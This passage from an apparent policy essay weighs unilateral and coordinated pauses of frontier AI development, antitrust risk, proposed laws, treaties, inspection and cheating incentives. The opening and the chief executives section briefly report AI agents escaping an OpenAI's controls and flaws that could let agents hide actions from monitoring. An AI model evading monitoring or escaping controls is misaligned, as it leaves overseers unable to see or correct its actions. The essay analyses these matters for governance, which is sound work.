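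Even outsiders with some access may be unable to confirm that a pause has fixed the problem. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow down.

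A company can make its pause more persuasive by describing the danger that prompted it. OpenAI described how its agents had escaped, so other developers could look for the same weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had no incident to describe in November, so a rival that considers its own safeguards adequate could more easily ignore its decision. But disclosing every detail of a dangerous ability might help someone else reproduce it.

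Amodei's alternative is a "race to the top" in safety practices. In November he wrote that this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for one that is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to set an example also encourages others to race. If Amodei is right that a company can set an example from second place, the case for staying in front is weaker. Mowshowitz also worries that applicants may praise Anthropic's practices mainly to get hired, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits.

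The main weakness in the case for persuasion is that nobody has shown it working. Anthropic's summer pause and OpenAI's September pause each had their own causes. On the day Amodei announced his company's delay, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay that proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI should become. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes these proposals but no matching delay at OpenAI. Clearer evidence would be a rival that paused without having had an incident of its own and gave the first company's decision as its reason.

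The evidence on governments is also mixed. In the week that OpenAI announced its September pause, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The White House signed an accord with leading developers on voluntary safety measures four days after OpenAI's announcement, which was probably too soon for the pause to have been the main cause.

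### What the chief executives' statements show

Some of the best evidence about rivals' attitudes is their response to the essay Amodei published on the morning of 12 September, which called for slower development. Within nine hours, the leaders of three competitors had endorsed it, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier". Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

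These statements weaken the claim that every rival wants to continue at full speed whatever the others do. They also make it easier for each company to propose a joint slowdown, because the others have publicly accepted the idea. Altman made one decision that may have been costly. He said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But a company can delay going public without slowing its research, and may lose little by doing so.

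None of the three promised to slow down alone or to match a rival that did. They were responding to an essay that asked companies and governments to act together, so their agreement does not show how they would respond to one actor pausing alone. They may also have meant different things by "pace", since a company can support outside evaluators without accepting any limit on training. Public support required little of them and might have helped them avoid stricter laws at a time when many members of Congress wanted to act.

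The statements did not cover the Chinese developers either. Berkowitz found no similar change of mind in China, and Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead allowed. Under that condition, the leading American companies could pause together for several months, but one company that is only a few months ahead of the next could pause alone for much less time.

That evening David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know they were seeking favourable regulation or trying to influence the election. OpenAI paused eight days later, but only after an agent had escaped its controls. Anthropic's delay, announced 11 weeks after the dare, comes closer to what Sacks asked for, though the company continued most of its research. Neither Google DeepMind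 nor SpaceXAI appears to have announced a training pause by early December.

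## Proposals for stopping together

If every frontier developer stopped at once, a researcher who resigned from one could not resume the same work at another, and cloud providers would have to find other customers for any chips the developers gave up. A coordinated stop can therefore have a much lower leakage rate than a unilateral one. The rate depends on who takes part and what happens to anyone who breaks the agreement. Proposals range from unenforceable promises to treaties with inspectors.

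### Promises that depend on what others do

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. It risked little, because it would never have to stop alone. But if every developer makes such an offer, they can all keep their word without anyone stopping. To turn the offers into a pause, the companies would need a common start date and someone to confirm that everyone had stopped. Anthropic expects cheating to be harder to detect than with other technologies, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment.

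Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" that July made no promise and did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

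According to an early count that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, based on LinkedIn's staff figures, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceXAI was absent. The cautious wording attracted senior people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, but it also limits what we can infer from their support. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, complained that "emerging risks" might mean anything from models that break out of tests to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right.

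*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* sets out a pledge that would require a much greater sacrifice from its signatories. Each would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory signed too. They could take leave, walk out, or do only safety research at work. A website would keep their names secret until enough people had signed, but publish a running total for each company under a label such as "Org A". The idea draws partly on the example of biologists who agreed to halt their own work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

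Choosing N is difficult. In the proposal's example, three companies have 27, 98 and 125 signatures. If N is 100, nobody stops work. If N is 25, all 250 people do, but the company that loses 27 may be barely affected. Because every company must reach N, one with loyal or frightened staff can also block the whole walkout. The suggested list of seven companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose employees might face punishment worse than dismissal. Researchers in the US on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

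If enough researchers signed, the walkout would keep them from working for rivals more reliably than a company's pause can, because they themselves would be refusing the work. But their employers would still have the weights and chips, and could continue with the remaining staff and AI agents. The proposal's author accepts that researchers may not be able to have such a large effect for much longer.

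### Agreements between companies

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. They left the terms to the companies.

A more detailed scheme dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

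1. Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who then pause work on their own similar models.
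4. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The developers resume the paused work once they have met certain safety thresholds.

Evidence of danger starts the pause, so the companies don't have to agree on a date, and each can continue its unrelated work. But Alaga and Schuett don't specify how bad a result must be to count as a failure, or how similar another model must be to be paused too. A developer facing an expensive pause would have good reason to dispute both. For example, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 for failing its alignment tests, Anthropic and Google could not have judged whether their own models were similar without details that OpenAI would normally keep secret.

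Under this scheme, a researcher could not continue the paused work by moving to another member company. The limits on publication and the extra security would also slow diffusion. Members would have to avoid releasing frontier models with open weights, since nobody could restrict access to them afterwards. The chips would probably stay in use, because developers would plan other projects to fill the gap. A company outside the scheme could still hire people from member companies and continue the paused work.

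### Why competition law may forbid a joint pause

A joint pause might be illegal in the United States. It is, in form, an agreement between competitors to delay new products, and the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, whatever the companies' reasons.

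Felstead compares the legal risk of the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe:

| What makes a developer pause | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have no agreement |
| A formal agreement with its rivals | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |
| A separate contract with an auditor that all the companies use | Lower, but one company's failed test still limits the others' output |
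| A law | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The terms that would make companies trust a pause would also make the pause easier to challenge in court. Anyone who sues under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must first prove that an agreement existed. A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, regular inspections and penalties for cheating would all help to prove it. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but companies would have less reason to rely on it.

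The companies could argue that the pause makes people safer, but that defence has failed before. An engineers' association banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from these companies. But the companies would still risk years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government approves the pause.

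On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google endorsed Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they cite the employees' July petition as an early sign of coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

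The claim looks hard to prove from these facts. The executives publicly supported an idea, but none of them promised the others a slowdown, and US law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules. The plaintiffs still sued after only six days. If the companies signed an agreement to pause, future plaintiffs would have the written evidence that the current ones seem to lack.

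Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust cases may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. In *Lawfare*, Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC publish guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. New guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not prevent customers or states from suing. Amodei has asked the government to mediate "or at least enable" talks between the companies.

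The companies have signed one joint document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, but not the speed of development (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord therefore does not restrict the movement of staff, weights or chips, though its audits could give outsiders some of the access they would need to verify a later pause.

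### National laws

A national law can slow every developer in a country, including those that would never sign an agreement. Researchers who left one company could not do the restricted work at another or at their own start-up, and cloud providers could not rent out chips for it. A law would also largely solve the antitrust problem.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for such a law:

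1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit frontier models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
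5. The government paces the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the idea of a waiting period, but doubts that anyone can yet measure risk well enough to avoid disputes over which models to block. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety. Auditors would check how each company divides its chips, but would not have to decide which projects count as safety research, because companies would publish nearly all the code and results from that share. A company that used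 its safety compute to make its models more capable would give its discoveries to its rivals. The chips would also stay in use at the company that already has them, so a slowdown would free few for others.

Other critics think no slowdown is enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if Anthropic's 14-day waits, one for each generation, delayed progress by their full length, they would add up to only 12 weeks.

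A national law also leaves foreign rivals free to continue, and a badly chosen one could make the world less safe. In Gan's two-country model, the risk of global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A cap on the leader's monthly risk makes the leader's programme safer but raises the global risk to 97%. A delay before researchers can use each new model, much like Amodei's waiting period, raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up.

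A rule that fixed capability research at 5% of the leader's compute and safety research at 25% would spread the delay more evenly and lower the global risk to 41%. These figures depend on the doubtful assumption that all danger ends when the first country finishes, but they are still a reason to prefer rules about compute when a foreign rival is close behind.

### Agreements between states

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members accepted four main terms:

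- **Training limits:** members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².
- **Consolidated chips:** they would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to a monitored site.
- **Research restrictions:** they would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify.
- **Inspection:** an international body would track chips and check how members used them.

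The limits on training and on chips support each other. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not do much. But if better methods cut the compute needed tenfold each year, then after two years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. The research restrictions are meant to prevent that.

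Such a treaty would do more than any weaker agreement to keep work from moving elsewhere. Researchers could not legally continue the work in any member country, and nobody could use a large cluster without the inspectors' knowledge. The treaty would have less effect on model weights, because members could keep using existing models and nobody could recall published weights. A stolen model would still be useful to a criminal, but a developer could not legally train a much better one from it.

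The AI Futures Project's Plan A would allow more development. In this scenario, which Gan summarises, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in the audited clusters. Researchers work openly, which makes it harder for either country to build a secret lead.

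Plan A would let people benefit from much better AI before the pause. But the two countries would have to guard models as capable as top human experts, and anyone who stole one could use it for research. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a model, which would make theft and secret use less dangerous.

### What inspectors could and could not check

Large data centres would be the easiest part of an agreement to check. Inspectors could compare the chips they find there with the sales records of the few factories that make advanced ones, look for unexplained electricity use, and examine training records. Outside evaluators and whistleblowers could report research that left no trace in those records.

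Chips that have already disappeared are harder to find. If inspectors found 95% of the 660,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, the remaining 33,000 would still be enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations, provided someone could gather and power them in secret.

Even if inspectors could see every chip, they might not know what the chips were doing. Reinforcement learning, for example, looks a lot like serving customers, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks. Reading the code would help, but it could reveal commercial or military secrets, and governments often reject arms control for that reason. Inspectors also cannot prove that a country has deleted a model or that its researchers have stopped developing ideas on paper.

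The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes Anthropic's plan as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic agrees that it would be difficult. It cites the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but notes that such verification systems took decades to build.

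### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A country can keep an agreement without perfect inspection if cheating doesn't pay. Gan models a leading country and a follower that both pause, with these invented payoffs for each:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 3.2 if it secretly continues and the other country does not respond in time
- 1.0 if both race

Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. If they find it within w months, the other country resumes development and the cheat receives only the racing payoff. The chance that they miss it is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if:

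2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

Solving for m gives m ≥ 0.383/w, so a country with less time to respond needs more monitoring. Each country pays 27m for monitoring and will spend at most 1.5, its gain from cooperating instead of racing, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

Gan sets w equal to the follower's catch-up time, since the leader must respond before the follower passes it. At the start of the pause this is 12 months, as in the earlier example. During the pause, the gap between the countries stays the same, but their stock of chips continues to grow. If compute doubles every six months, a secret programme that begins two years into the pause has 16 times as much compute as one that begins at the start. The follower's own research then runs four times as fast, though it learns from the leader no faster than before,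 so its catch-up time falls to 5.74 months.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months after 18.9 months. From then on, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would exceed the benefit of cooperation, so each country would rather race and receive a payoff of 1.0.

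Changes to the agreement can move that date a long way. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, cooperation can't start at all. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation can last only until month 10.9. It can last until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, because cooperation is then safer and worth more.

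A treaty that kept both countries from adding chips would stop the catch-up time from shrinking. This is a strong argument for including chip production in any long pause, such as the five-year pause in Plan A. More evenly matched countries have less time to respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, an agreement would be possible only with much cheaper monitoring.

The exact dates deserve little weight, since nobody has measured what governments would gain or lose. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself, although in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a cheating follower passes the leader but still finishes second after the leader restarts. The result also changes if racing is as dangerous as in Gan's other calculations. In that case, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so it cannot credibly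 threaten to respond, and cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

### Objections and replies

In Gan's example, monitoring deters cheating at the start of the pause even though it would catch only 32% of secret programmes in time. This partly answers sceptics of any agreement, who expect somebody to cheat. But a government might not accept a 68% chance that a rival's secret programme would succeed. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times the most either country would pay. Cheaper inspection is therefore probably more useful than harsher penalties.

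An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute even if some other states stayed out. The two countries could refuse to sell chips to those states, which would be effective while so few factories can make the chips. States outside the agreement could still hire researchers and improve published models, and would become a greater threat as better methods reduced the compute they needed.

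The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. They could prevent scientists from publishing ideas or even testing them on a few chips, and officials would struggle to separate dangerous work from safety research that uses the same methods. Plan A's openness and a minimum share of compute for safety would interfere less with what scientists may study. But if research continued freely, the limits on training would become outdated sooner.

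Another worry is that an agreement would give too much power to whoever controlled it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and a slowdown could help the leading company keep its position. Legislation would partly answer this objection because elected politicians would set the rules, but it would also give governments more control over who may use large amounts of compute. An agreement could limit that power with an end date, published decisions and courts that can overturn them. Racing could also concentrate power, since the winner might gain more of it than any regulator.

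Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI would otherwise cure diseases sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, delaying it by one year would result in 10 million deaths. A pause of that length would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all 8.2 billion people by more than 0.12 percentage points. People who think such a disaster is almost impossible, or that a pause would not make it less likely, can reasonably reject this argument for pausing. Most proposals would also let people keep using existing models, so they would lose only the additional benefits of better ones.

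Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The first is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a verified agreement that includes China. Lifland disputes the third and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

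Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but he estimates that the whole American lead over China is no longer than that, which is why his plan depends heavily on chip controls. If Lifland is right that safety will take many years, even effective chip controls would probably not provide enough time without China's agreement.
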